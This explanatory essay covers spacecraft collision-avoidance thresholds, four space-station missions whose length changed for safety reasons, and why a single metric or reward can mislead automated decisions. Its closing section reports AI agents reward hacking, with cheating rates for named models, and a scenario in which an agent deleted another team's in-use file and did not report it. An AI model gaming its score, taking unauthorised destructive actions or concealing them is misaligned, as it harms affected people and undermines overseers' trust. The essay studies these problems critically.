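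| Threshold | Burns a year, good tracking | Risk remaining | Burns a year, poor tracking | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 11% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 (red) | 1.7 | 1.1% | 7.8 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 (yellow) | 2.6 | 0.1% | 16 | 1% |
| 3 in 10 million | 3.9 | 0.003% | 28 | 0.03% |

With good tracking, dodging at the red limit removes nearly all the risk from tracked objects, and dodging at the yellow limit too adds about one more burn a year. With poor tracking, the station would burn more than four times as often at the red limit and still face nine times as much risk. Better tracking reduces both burns and risk, while changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. The real station does somewhat better than the formula predicts, because controllers can wait for new data and cancel a burn they no longer need.

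None of this helps against debris that nobody can track. Some parts of the station have shields that can withstand objects up to about 1 cm, but in 2011 the US network could track objects only down to about 10 cm in low orbit. Newer radar has since narrowed that gap. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) reports about 50,000 trackable objects in orbit and some 100 million pieces a few millimetres across. Most debris is therefore too small to track, and the important decision is how much shielding to build against it.

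### Satellites that dodge automatically

Starlink satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a limit about 300 times stricter than the station's red limit. Darth Sahara (2026) notes in *SpaceX за полгода выполнила 207 152 манёвра уклонения от столкновений Starlink* that the system is automatic. SpaceX reported to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the satellites, that they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. The average satellite moved roughly 36 to 46 times a year, depending on its generation.

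*Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the number of avoidance maneuvers in the previous six months at 148,696. Such figures are hard to compare over longer periods. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding pointed out that SpaceX lowered its threshold for maneuvering in 2025, which raised the count even if the orbits were no more dangerous.

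Nearly all of these manoeuvres are unnecessary in hindsight. At a collision probability of exactly 3 in 10 million, a satellite would have to dodge more than 3 million times, on average, to prevent one collision. SpaceX can accept that because a manoeuvre disrupts little on a Starlink satellite, which has no sleeping crew and no cargo craft on its way. The station can have both, so its managers have reasons to set C/L higher.

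Scale is the other reason to automate. *Collision avoidance*, a page by Germany's space agency, DLR, says many satellite operators still rely on on-call staff to start each manoeuvre, and argues that they will need to automate as conjunctions multiply. NASA had a small version of this problem early in the station's life, when Houston sent Moscow so many notices that it overworked the staff there, and the partners had to agree on better criteria for sending them.

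### China's complaint and the problem of two pilots

Another spacecraft's path can be harder to predict than that of debris because the spacecraft may manoeuvre. In December 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had dodged Starlink satellites on July 1 and October 21 that year, with three astronauts aboard each time. China said that in the October case the satellite kept manoeuvring, and Chinese controllers could not predict its path because they did not know the manoeuvring strategy. The United States replied in January 2022 that it had found no significant probability of collision in either case and would have warned China if it had.

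The two accounts are compatible. An operator who knows a satellite's planned path can calculate a tiny probability of collision, while one who has only radar tracking of a moving target may have good reason to dodge. The Chinese controllers didn't have the planned path, and more careful judgment would not have supplied it. If both operators had dodged without telling each other, their craft could have moved into each other's new path.

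Operators now reduce that danger by sharing their planned paths and agreeing on who moves. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees that the other satellite will make any early manoeuvres and Starlink will make those close to the encounter. If the other satellite fails to move, the Starlink satellite still has time to do so. SpaceX reported that, outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

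Coordination with China is still difficult. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share their satellites' planned paths or contact details. A Chinese satellite caused the most Starlink manoeuvres, 1,809. AMOS's *2025 Key Findings International SSA STM Operator Exchange* (2026) reports that operators at a workshop also called communication with China a major challenge, but some had begun to arrange avoidance manoeuvres through personal contacts there. A new United Nations expert group met in Vienna in February 2026 to work on sharing such information between countries, according to Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026).

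### Should a crewed station dodge automatically?

The main benefit would be time. A station that could plan and carry out a burn in minutes could have moved in March 2009, when the corrected data arrived after the deadline. It could also delay ordinary decisions until the tracking improved, and so avoid some burns. This is why Howorth wanted a way to manoeuvre after late warnings. But a later burn has to be larger, and the station's engines and structure limit how large it can be.

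The main danger is that a computer would act quickly on bad data. During the 1999 alert, faulty data produced early collision probabilities as high as 1 in 100. An automatic system with a simple red limit would have fired the engines at once. Programmers could add NASA's validity checks, but in March 2009 those checks would have rejected the probability that sent the crew to the Soyuz. The computer would need a separate rule for alarming but unreliable data, and in those cases sheltering the crew would usually be better than a burn.

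A computer could also lack information about what the crew is doing. In July 2009 a shuttle's docking disturbed the station's orbit, and new predictions showed a red-level pass while the crew would be asleep. Controllers had the shuttle push the station clear before bedtime. Software can account for spacewalks, dockings and sleep if someone keeps its schedule up to date, but an error in that schedule could then endanger the crew.

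Controllers' intuition adds little here, because they rely on the same tracking data as the computer. They are more useful for questioning the data, calling another operator and weighing what a burn would disrupt. On the station, a burn usually disrupts little. The burns in November 2024 and April 2025 did not delay a cargo launch or a spacewalk due within two days. A dodge that added months to a journey, as in Anderson's example, would be a much harder choice.

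For ordinary alerts, the computer should prepare a burn, check the new path against other tracked objects and wait for the flight director's approval. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. For a late warning above the red threshold with reliable data, it could move to level 6, where it would announce the burn and carry it out unless the crew or the ground stopped it in time. It should not fire the engines by itself during a spacewalk or a docking. Before the station used such a system, controllers could run it alongside their own process for several years and compare its choices with theirs. Because there are so few real burns each year, they would learn more from the many conjunctions in which the right choice was not to move.

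## What happened when the safer choice changed the length of a mission?

Between 2022 and 2026, officials on the ground changed the length of four space station missions because they thought the original plan was too risky. Three crews stayed longer because of faults in their capsules, and one came home early because an astronaut fell ill. The change in length was a poor measure of the danger. Much of the added time came from waiting for a relief crew, and some of the most useful safety measures, such as finding everyone a seat in a working capsule, added no time.

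### A capsule without coolant

On December 14, 2022, coolant began spraying from Soyuz MS-22, the Russian capsule that had brought Sergey Prokopyev, Dmitri Petelin and Frank Rubio to the International Space Station and was due to take them home in March. The Space Review reported that the leak went on for hours until no coolant was left. Without coolant, the capsule could not carry away the heat from its equipment and passengers.

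Engineers studied how hot the capsule would get on the way down. They concluded that it was unfit for a normal return but could still be used in an emergency, according to NASA. A dangerously hot ride is better than staying on a station that is losing air. In January, after discussions with NASA, the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, decided to launch another capsule, MS-23, with nobody aboard (Fox 5 New York, *Russia to replace crew capsule at space station after coolant leak*, 2023).

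In the meantime, the crew needed a lifeboat. People give off heat, so engineers thought the damaged capsule might stay cool enough with two passengers but not three. The agencies moved Rubio's custom-made seat liner to a docked Dragon, where he would have been the fifth passenger in an evacuation, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA and Roscosmos Implement More Soyuz MS-22 Contingency Plans*. The move made an evacuation safer for all three men and didn't change anyone's return date.

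MS-23 arrived in late February, so the crew could have gone home in it almost on schedule. But their replacements had been due to fly up in it in March and now had to wait for another Soyuz. Rubio and his crewmates stayed until September to keep the station staffed, so most of the extra six months did not make the trip home safer. Rubio spent 371 days in space, an American record. He said afterwards that he would probably have turned the mission down if NASA had asked him before training to spend a year away from his family.

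Investigators never fully settled the cause. Officials blamed a micrometeoroid, a natural speck of rock, and some people linked it to a meteor shower on little evidence. In February 2023 a Russian cargo craft at the station also lost its coolant, which made a manufacturing fault harder to dismiss, although Roscosmos again blamed an impact. MS-22 landed safely without a crew in March, but nobody could examine the hole because the radiator was on a section that burns up during re-entry. Investigators could also learn little from the landing about how three people would have fared, since their body heat was part of the problem.

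### Starliner loses its thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024, for a test flight that NASA had planned to last 8 to 14 days. As Starliner neared the International Space Station the next day, its fault-detection software shut off five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters. The capsule could no longer move forward and had only weak control over where it pointed. It could not dock unless some of the thrusters started working again, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, an account of NASA's later investigation.

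Wilmore took manual control and held the capsule within 250 metres of the station. Williams told the USS Constitution Museum that she watched the displays and led him through the procedures because his hands were busy. Controllers then test-fired the five disabled thrusters, using a technique they had prepared before the flight, and recovered four. That was enough to dock, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

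Manual control kept the capsule steady while ground controllers fixed the problem, but Wilmore could not have docked by skill alone. SpaceQ reports that investigators found his flying had not specifically contributed to the shutdowns, but thought the flight software's demands on the thrusters probably had.

The crew and controllers also had to depart from their plans. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that "flight rules were appropriately challenged" during the approach. The investigators agreed with the decision to continue. Backing away to try again, or returning straight to Earth, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in more danger.

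Boeing's public account that summer was more positive. *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) quoted Wilmore as being tempted to rate the capsule's handling a "one", the best possible score. This is consistent with the investigators' findings, because a capsule can respond precisely to its pilot even when one more failure would be disastrous.

### The argument over the ride home

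Once Wilmore and Williams were on the station, NASA had weeks to decide how they would leave it. NASA could fly them home in Starliner, or send Starliner back empty and have them wait for seats on a Dragon.

Starliner would need the same thrusters to back away from the station and to hold its direction during the deorbit burn. Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground and found that a Teflon seal could swell and block the flow of propellant. They also learned that the housings around the thrusters got much hotter than expected. These findings helped explain the failures, but NASA still could not tell how much more use the thrusters could take. "We just don't know," said Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, in collectSPACE's *Boeing Starliner to land uncrewed, astronauts to return with SpaceX* (2024).

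Doubt of this kind can matter more than the risk estimate itself. As an illustration, imagine engineers who are 90% confident in a model that puts the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 1,000. If the model is wrong, they think the chance is 1 in 20. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 1/20 ≈ 0.6%

or about 1 in 170, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Halving the model's own estimate would barely help. Raising confidence in the model from 90% to 99% would reduce the overall risk to about 1 in 670. NASA spent the summer on tests that might have provided that confidence, and Bowersox thought until a week before the decision that they might succeed.

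Using Dragon also had drawbacks. The next Dragon mission, Crew-9, would have to leave two of its four astronauts behind to free seats for the return. The station would have to support two extra people for months, and they would need spacesuits compatible with Dragon. Crew-9 also needed Starliner's docking port, so NASA had to choose by late August, according to SpaceNews. But the astronauts had already completed the parts of the test flight that needed people aboard, so NASA would lose little by bringing Starliner back empty.

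On August 24, NASA polled the heads of its space station, commercial crew and flight operations organisations, its engineering, medical and safety authorities, and four of its field centres. All of them favoured returning Starliner empty, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty, Still Confident in Boeing* (2024). Boeing's program manager told his staff that it was not the decision they had hoped for. Wilmore and Williams had no separate vote, though the flight operations directorate includes the astronaut corps. The directorate's head said the two astronauts fully supported the decision. Isaacman wrote that they had pressed for data, testing and attention from senior leaders.

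The unanimous vote followed a bitter argument. Investigators interviewed 66 people, some of whom described yelling in meetings and pressure not to disagree. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one was decisive. Some engineers felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had formed nearly the opposite impression, writing in early 2025 that NASA had presumed risk and demanded proof of safety. Panel members had watched some of the meetings, including the final review, while the investigators interviewed participants later about what it had been like to object. The interviews are better evidence of whether people felt free to dissent, though they depend on memories of a stressful summer. In both accounts, it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Charlie Precourt, a panel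 member and former shuttle commander, later blamed this partly on NASA's failure to declare a mishap during the flight, according to Gizmodo.

### What the empty landing showed

Starliner left on September 6 and landed safely in New Mexico. For about three weeks, until Crew-9 arrived, Wilmore and Williams had no proper seats in a return craft. In an emergency, they would have ridden on improvised foam padding in the cargo area of another Dragon.

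During the descent, one of the crew module's thrusters failed, though not one of those that had worried NASA all summer. Only one other thruster could do its job, and the investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed anyone aboard. The safety panel thought this confirmed that the decision was wise. But the second thruster did not fail, and Wilmore and Williams would have survived that particular flight. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, gave a stronger reason for the decision, saying that NASA "didn't have confidence in the certainty of the thruster performance," The Space Review reported. Nobody could tell from one safe landing whether the danger had been 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, but a failure that nobody had predicted did suggest that engineers understood the capsule less well than they thought.

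Wilmore and Williams splashed down in a Dragon on March 18, 2025, after 286 days in space. NASA had planned to bring them back in February, but their relief crew's capsule was not ready.

In February 2026, NASA published the investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category covers any accident that costs more than $2 million, and this one cost about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The investigators blamed NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's poor systems engineering, and NASA's desire for two companies that could carry crews. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk of more failures without resolving the overheating.

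The decision to launch mattered most, because by the time people were debating how to bring the crew home, the crew depended on thrusters that engineers did not fully understand. Fortune (2025) reported that Wilmore took part of the blame and said there were questions he "did not, at the time, know" he needed to ask. According to Spaceflight Now, in June 2026 Boeing and NASA had still not closed 6 of the flight's 28 anomalies, and Starliner's next flight, without a crew, had no date.

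### A cracked window on Shenzhou-20

Chen Dong, Chen Zhongrui and Wang Jie were due to leave China's Tiangong space station on November 5, 2025, after about six months. They had already handed over to the relief crew, which had arrived a few days earlier in Shenzhou-21. On the morning of November 5, the China Manned Space Agency postponed their return because tiny pieces of debris might have hit their capsule, Shenzhou-20, as Zhao (2025) reported in *Space debris delays return of Shenzhou XX astronauts*.

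The agency then announced that the capsule's window had fine cracks. After engineers studied photographs, ran simulations and did wind tunnel tests, the agency decided the capsule was not safe enough to carry people. On November 14, the three men went home in Shenzhou-21, nine days late. The relief crew had only the damaged capsule until Shenzhou-22 arrived without a crew on November 25. China could launch Shenzhou-22 so quickly because it keeps a spare rocket and spacecraft ready during each crewed mission.

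Until Shenzhou-22 arrived, three people would have lacked a seat in a sound capsule whatever the agency did. If everyone had waited, six people would have shared the three seats in the sound capsule. Sending the first crew home in that capsule left the second crew without one, but it ended the danger for three people and halved the number using the station's supplies. It also meant that no one would have to decide who got the seats in an emergency.

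The agency explained its decisions in brief announcements and said little about what the crew thought or whether anyone disagreed. Shenzhou-20 landed empty in January 2026, and officials said it looked generally normal from the outside. As with Starliner, the landing shows only that the capsule survived one return.

### Crew-11 comes home early

On January 7, 2026, an astronaut on the International Space Station fell ill. The astronaut was soon stable, but doctors could not fully diagnose the illness with the equipment on board. NASA could treat the astronaut on the station until the planned return in mid-February, bring the crew down within hours as an emergency, or arrange an ordinary return about a month early.

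Isaacman chose the early return the next day, after consulting James Polk, NASA's chief medical officer, and other leaders. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Decides to Bring Crew-11 Home Early, But Not an Emergency* reports that he called the decision his own. Polk's reason for returning early was the "lingering risk" of staying. An emergency descent would have brought the crew home several days sooner, but the patient was stable and gained more from waiting for good weather and giving the recovery team time to prepare.

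The patient's three crewmates had to leave too, because all four members of Crew-11 shared one Dragon and anyone left behind would have had no lifeboat. The capsule splashed down on January 15. Until Crew-12 arrived a month later, the station had three people aboard, only one of them a NASA astronaut. NASA had already cancelled a spacewalk that would have prepared the station for a new solar array, and it could not do another until more astronauts arrived.

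Mike Fincke, Crew-11's pilot, wrote before the return that going home was "the right call, even if it's a bit bittersweet", according to The Space Review. *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation* (2026) reports that NASA named Fincke as the patient the next month, at his request. His support is good evidence that NASA did not force the decision on him, but neither his support nor his recovery on Earth shows whether waiting would have harmed him.

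### What a count of days leaves out

| Mission | Change in time in space | Who decided | What determined the new return date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz MS-22 | About 6 months longer | Roscosmos, after discussions with NASA | When a relief crew could fly |
| Starliner | About 9 months longer | NASA's managers | Crew-9's schedule, then a late relief crew |
| Shenzhou-20 | 9 days longer | China Manned Space Agency | Tests of the damage, with another capsule already docked |
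| Crew-11 | About a month shorter | NASA's administrator | Weather and recovery plans |

The number of days added to or cut from a mission was a poor measure of how serious the change was. Starliner had by far the longest delay, but Wilmore and Williams had seats in a sound capsule for most of their extra months. The Shenzhou-20 delay was short, yet the decision left three people with only a damaged capsule for 11 days. Crew-11's early return left the station without more than half its crew for a month.

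A computer programmed to keep each mission as close as possible to its planned length would have chosen the rejected option every time, sending three crews home in capsules that engineers did not trust and keeping Fincke in orbit until February. A better-designed program could count lifeboat seats and supplies, and might have found the seat-liner solution for Rubio faster than people did. It would have had more trouble with Starliner, because the experts disagreed about how far to trust a model of the thrusters.

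Managers on the ground had good reasons to make these decisions themselves. They didn't have to decide within minutes, and the evidence came from laboratories, wind tunnels and medical specialists on Earth. The decisions also affected people outside the crew, such as the two astronauts who lost their seats on Crew-9. But the crew bore most of the danger and usually had less say. Rubio's comment suggests that officials could at least have asked astronauts before launch how they would feel about a much longer stay.

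Having one person clearly responsible also helped. Isaacman decided on Crew-11's return in a day and publicly took responsibility for it. The Starliner decision took more than two months, mostly because the engineering was harder, but the investigators also found that overlapping roles at NASA and Boeing had left people unsure who was in charge.

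## Why can a computer not simply choose the least added travel time?

Anderson imagines a spacecraft heading for a piece of debris. Its computer finds a way to dodge, but the new path adds several months to the journey, and the crew would probably reject it. Anderson argues that even a computer programmed to choose the safe path that adds the least time could choose wrongly, because the added time might force the crew to abandon the mission or expose them to dangers the computer did not anticipate.

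Added travel time is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. A computer that minimised only travel time would accept a large risk of collision to save a day. It could make good choices using a different metric, but people would have to decide what that metric includes.

### Would a dodge really add months?

A dodge would rarely add months by itself. In free space, moving 10 km to one side in a day takes a change in speed of 10,000 m ÷ 86,400 s, or about 0.12 metres per second. Once the debris had passed, an equal burn in the opposite direction would stop the drift. The spacecraft that carried the Curiosity rover to Mars made a routine course correction more than 20 times as large as both burns combined. Even without the second burn, the spacecraft carrying the crew would be about 1,800 km off course after six months, a distance it would cover in minutes.

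Dodges near Earth also take little propellant. The National Research Council's *Protecting the Space Station from Meteoroids and Orbital Debris* (1997) puts the change in velocity for each one at less than 1 metre per second. The station would usually need no extra propellant, because a dodge could replace one of the burns that regularly raise its orbit.

The later the warning, the more a spacecraft must change its speed to avoid a collision. Moving 10 km takes a change of 2.8 metres per second with an hour's notice, but at least 167 with a minute's notice, even with engines that could deliver it instantly. An onboard sensor could give about a minute's warning at most. In 1997, the National Research Council calculated that a hypothetical sensor able to spot debris 500 km away would give the space station less than a minute's warning. The station would need about 30 seconds to reach 1 metre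 per second and another 100 seconds to move its own length. Sensors have improved since then, but natural meteoroids between the planets often approach even faster than debris in Earth orbit.

Most of the particles that could pierce a hull in deep space are too small to track, so a crew could not dodge them. The same is true of most debris in Earth orbit.

A dodge could still add months to a trip indirectly, by using propellant the crew needed for a faster route. *3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship* describes a 90-day trip that would halve the radiation dose of a 180-day one, but would need about a dozen tanker flights before each launch window. A spacecraft that used up part of that propellant might have to take the slower route. A dodge could also make a crew waiting in Earth orbit, where nearly all tracked debris is, miss its launch window. Efficient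 routes to Mars open about every 26 months, so the crew could be delayed by two years.

Anderson's example is therefore possible but unusual, though the choice between time and danger is common. Managers faced it on all four shortened or extended station missions, none of which involved avoiding a collision.

### What a delay costs

A longer journey affects several things at once, and few of the costs grow steadily with each day.

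| What changes | How the cost grows |
|---|---|
| Food | Very little until stores run low, then steeply. Four people eat roughly 650 kg in 90 days, including packaging |
| Air and water | Slowly while recycling works. A breakdown could force the crew to ration both |
| Spare parts | The chance of running out rises faster than the length of the trip |
| Radiation | Roughly in proportion to time, with occasional jumps from solar storms |
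| Illness and fatigue | More days for someone to fall ill, far from a hospital |
| Propellant | Depends on the path. A slower route may use less |
| Later chances to abort | Can disappear suddenly when a return window closes or the reserve is gone |

Spare parts show why the timing of a delay matters. Suppose a pump fails on average once every 300 days and the crew carries three spares. On a 600-day mission, the chance of a fourth failure, which would leave them without a pump, is about 14%. Adding 90 days makes the mission 15% longer but raises that chance to 20%, a relative increase of about 40%.

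Scientists have measured radiation exposure more directly. The main source between the planets is galactic cosmic rays, fast particles from outside the solar system that are hard to block. *Space radiation measurements during the Artemis I lunar mission* (George, Gaza and colleagues, 2024) reports the doses inside an uncrewed Orion capsule in 2022, in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects biological harm. Away from Earth, the capsule received 0.96 to 1.24 mSv a day, compared with 0.68 on the space station. A more lightly shielded instrument on the way to Mars had measured 1.58 at a similar point in the solar cycle, and the Starship study uses 1.84.

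At those rates, a 90-day delay would add between 86 and 166 mSv, depending mostly on the shielding. NASA (2023) requires an astronaut's career dose from spaceflight to stay below 600 mSv, whatever the astronaut's age or sex. The delay could use up from a seventh to more than a quarter of that limit. An astronaut who had already made two six-month stays on the station would have received about 250 mSv, so the same delay might be acceptable for one crew member but not for another.

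A solar storm could add much more radiation. Orion's storm shelter should limit the dose from a large storm to 150 mSv, but each extra day increases the chance of a storm. George and colleagues concluded that a Mars mission might fit within the career limit. They also described a conflict between radiation policy, which favours short missions in heavily shielded spacecraft, and mission planners, who have good reasons to prefer long missions in light ones.

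### Three ways to dodge

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how choosing the least added travel time can fail. A computer has found three paths, and each extra day in space carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the crew to something other than this collision.

| Path | Added days | Collision risk | Risk from added days | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.00100 | 0 | 0.00100 |
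| B | 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00002 | 0.00012 |
| C | 90 | 0.00001 | 0.00090 | 0.00091 |

A computer would choose A if it minimised added travel time, and C if it minimised collision risk. B is about eight times safer than either, because it removes most of the collision risk and adds only two days.

For small risks, the total is approximately

total risk = p + r·d

where p is the collision risk, r is the risk of each extra day and d is the number of added days. Minimising the risk of collision amounts to setting r at zero, as if extra days were harmless. Minimising time amounts to making r so large that no reduction in collision risk could justify a single day. Neither assumption is reasonable.

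Choosing the safest path doesn't require a precise value of r. B is safer than A unless an extra day carries a risk above about 1 in 2,200, and safer than C unless that risk is below about 1 in a million. The true daily risk could be 40 times higher than the engineers' estimate, or nine times lower, and B would still be the safest. A computer could make this choice without anyone having to settle a difficult question of values.

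The comparison between A and C is much closer, and counting radiation changes it. The daily risk in the example covers only deaths during the mission. According to George and colleagues, the 600 mSv limit corresponds to an average 3% added risk of fatal cancer for a 35-year-old woman. If risk is proportional to dose, 90 days at Orion's rates would add about half a percent, which is more than 50 times the difference in total risk between A and C.

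Someone who dies of cancer decades later loses fewer years of life than someone who dies in space, so people may reasonably give the cancer death less weight. But if they count it as even 2% as bad as a death in space, A becomes better than C. B remains the best choice even if they count the two deaths equally.

### Could any single number work?

It would be easy to conclude from these failures that no single number can capture what matters on a mission. A theorem from decision theory shows that this goes too far. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). It concerns a person choosing between gambles, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome, and it requires the person's preferences to meet four conditions:

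- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

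If the preferences meet all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ p·u. A single function can cover deaths, delays, cancer and lost science. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Continuity also suggests a way to find the numbers. Set the utility of a safe return on time at 1 and the loss of the crew at 0. Then ask an astronaut what risk of death would be just worth taking to avoid coming home 90 days late. If the answer is 1 in 2,000, a safe but late return has a utility of 0.9995. Treating the two-day delay as no inconvenience, the expected utilities are

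A: 0.99900

B: 0.99988

C: 0.99909 × 0.9995 ≈ 0.99859

B is still best. A now beats C, even though C is slightly safer. An astronaut willing to accept a risk of more than about 1 in 11,000 to get home three months sooner should prefer A to C.

Anderson's example therefore uses the wrong number. Days of delay are one input to utility, and a computer that minimises them ignores the others. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable function exists if people's preferences are consistent. It does not specify the function, and there are good reasons to doubt that a crew and its managers would meet the conditions.

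### Where the conditions fail

People may have no settled preference between very different outcomes. An astronaut might be unable to compare a slightly higher risk of dying soon with three more months away from a sick parent. The astronaut might not be indifferent either, since making the delay a day shorter would not decide the choice. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of utility theory holds without completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. Later work by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok replaced the single utility function with a set of them, so that one gamble is better than another only if it is better under every function in the set.

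A computer could use such a set directly. Every plausible function in the example ranks B first, so the computer could recommend B with confidence. If B were unavailable, the functions would rank A and C in different orders, so the computer should leave that choice to people. They would still have to decide before the debris arrived, because doing nothing means taking path A.

Even if each person's preferences are consistent, crew members may disagree with each other and with managers on the ground. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under fairly mild conditions, a group that follows the same axioms as its members must rank options by a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so someone must still decide whether a 35-year-old's cancer risk should count for more than a 55-year-old's, and how much risk to the crew a scientific goal is worth. Anderson worries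 that a computer might put the mission ahead of one person's health, but a human manager could do the same. It's better to settle the weights before launch, with the crew's agreement, than to leave them hidden in the software.

Hard limits conflict with the theorem more directly. Suppose an astronaut is due to finish a mission with a career dose of 520 mSv. Path C would add at least 86 mSv and break NASA's limit. If the limit is absolute, no reduction in collision risk, however large, could justify C, and this violates the continuity condition. A computer can easily apply such limits by discarding every path that breaks one and comparing the rest.

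An absolute limit of 600 mSv would allow a dose of 599 mSv and forbid one of 601, though the difference in harm is tiny. If every path broke the limit, the computer would have no path to choose. The limit also came from an earlier trade-off. According to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), NASA's previous standard capped the added risk of fatal cancer at 3% and required 95% confidence that a planned career would stay under the cap. NASA later replaced that standard with a single dose limit for everyone. Officials can therefore change or waive a limit when they think the reasons are good enough.

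Firm limits are still useful because they are hard to argue away under pressure, and Challenger's engineers had none to cite. Under the same pressure, it would be easier to change the weights in a utility function. The best arrangement is probably to set a few limits that only people outside the immediate decision can change, and to use a utility calculation to choose among the options that meet them.

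Unforeseen outcomes are the hardest problem, because a utility function can rank only the outcomes that someone has described. In a harmless example from 2022, the Orion capsule turned 90 degrees for an engine burn while crossing the inner radiation belt, and the dose rate inside fell by about half. George and colleagues had not expected this, and worked out afterwards that the turn had put the bulkier parts of the spacecraft in the path of the particles. A planner that compared paths by dose before that flight would have missed an option that added no travel time.

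The surprise came in an area that scientists model unusually well. In *Validated space radiation exposure predictions from earth to mars during Artemis-I*, Slaba, Rahmanian and colleagues (2025) tested their models against measurements from Orion, the space station, deep space and Mars that they had not seen beforehand. Nobody can test predictions about a crew's morale in the eleventh month of a delay this way. People will miss things too, but they can notice when a situation is unlike any the software was built for and keep propellant and supplies in reserve.

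### Is reward enough?

AI researchers have had a similar argument about whether a single number can direct an intelligent machine. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing, and learns to act in ways that increase the total. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could account for all the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, because an agent in a rich enough world would have to develop them to earn more reward.

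Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that people and useful machines pursue several goals that can conflict. To combine the goals into one number, someone must decide in advance how much each matters. An agent that keeps a separate score for each goal can show people the trade-offs and adapt when priorities change without relearning everything. They also thought that an agent devoted to a single reward would be more likely to behave unsafely. Defenders of the original proposal can answer that any final choice between actions implies a ranking, which a single number might represent.

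*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, later made the disagreement more precise. It showed that some simple tasks can't be expressed by rewarding each step based only on the current situation and action. Suppose a spacecraft must pass two obstacles, either both on the left or both on the right. Let L and R be the rewards for going left or right at the second obstacle. L must be greater than R if the spacecraft went left at the first obstacle, but R must be greater than L if it went right, so no fixed pair of rewards works in both cases.

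The contradiction disappears if the description of the situation includes which way the spacecraft went the first time. With a career radiation limit, the description must also include the dose an astronaut has already received. That dose affects how undesirable another day in space is, so a program given only today's conditions cannot evaluate the extra day correctly.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that rewards of this kind cannot express many goals that involve several objectives, such as a rule that puts one strictly ahead of another, or an aversion to risk. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues identified von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, plus a fifth about treating delay consistently, as the conditions under which a single reward is sufficient. Whether reward is enough for a spacecraft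 therefore depends on the same questions about incomplete preferences and absolute limits.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton continued to defend learning from reward. They suggested that an agent could combine many measurements from the world into one reward and adjust the combination based on human feedback. That would help with a badly chosen metric, provided the feedback came before the damage. A crew could correct a scheduling assistant this way after a few bad days, but feedback after a collision would come too late.

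### Agents that satisfy the score

A computer that chose path A would be following its instructions exactly. Recent AI agents can cause a different problem, which researchers call reward hacking, by scoring well in ways their designers plainly did not intend. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes it as a difficult problem for developers who use reinforcement learning.

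The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of this behaviour in December 2026. For 20 models, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the worst result as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

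An agent told to reduce added travel time might use the propellant set aside for landing. The estimated arrival date would be earlier, and it might be months before anyone noticed the missing propellant. In a similar scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

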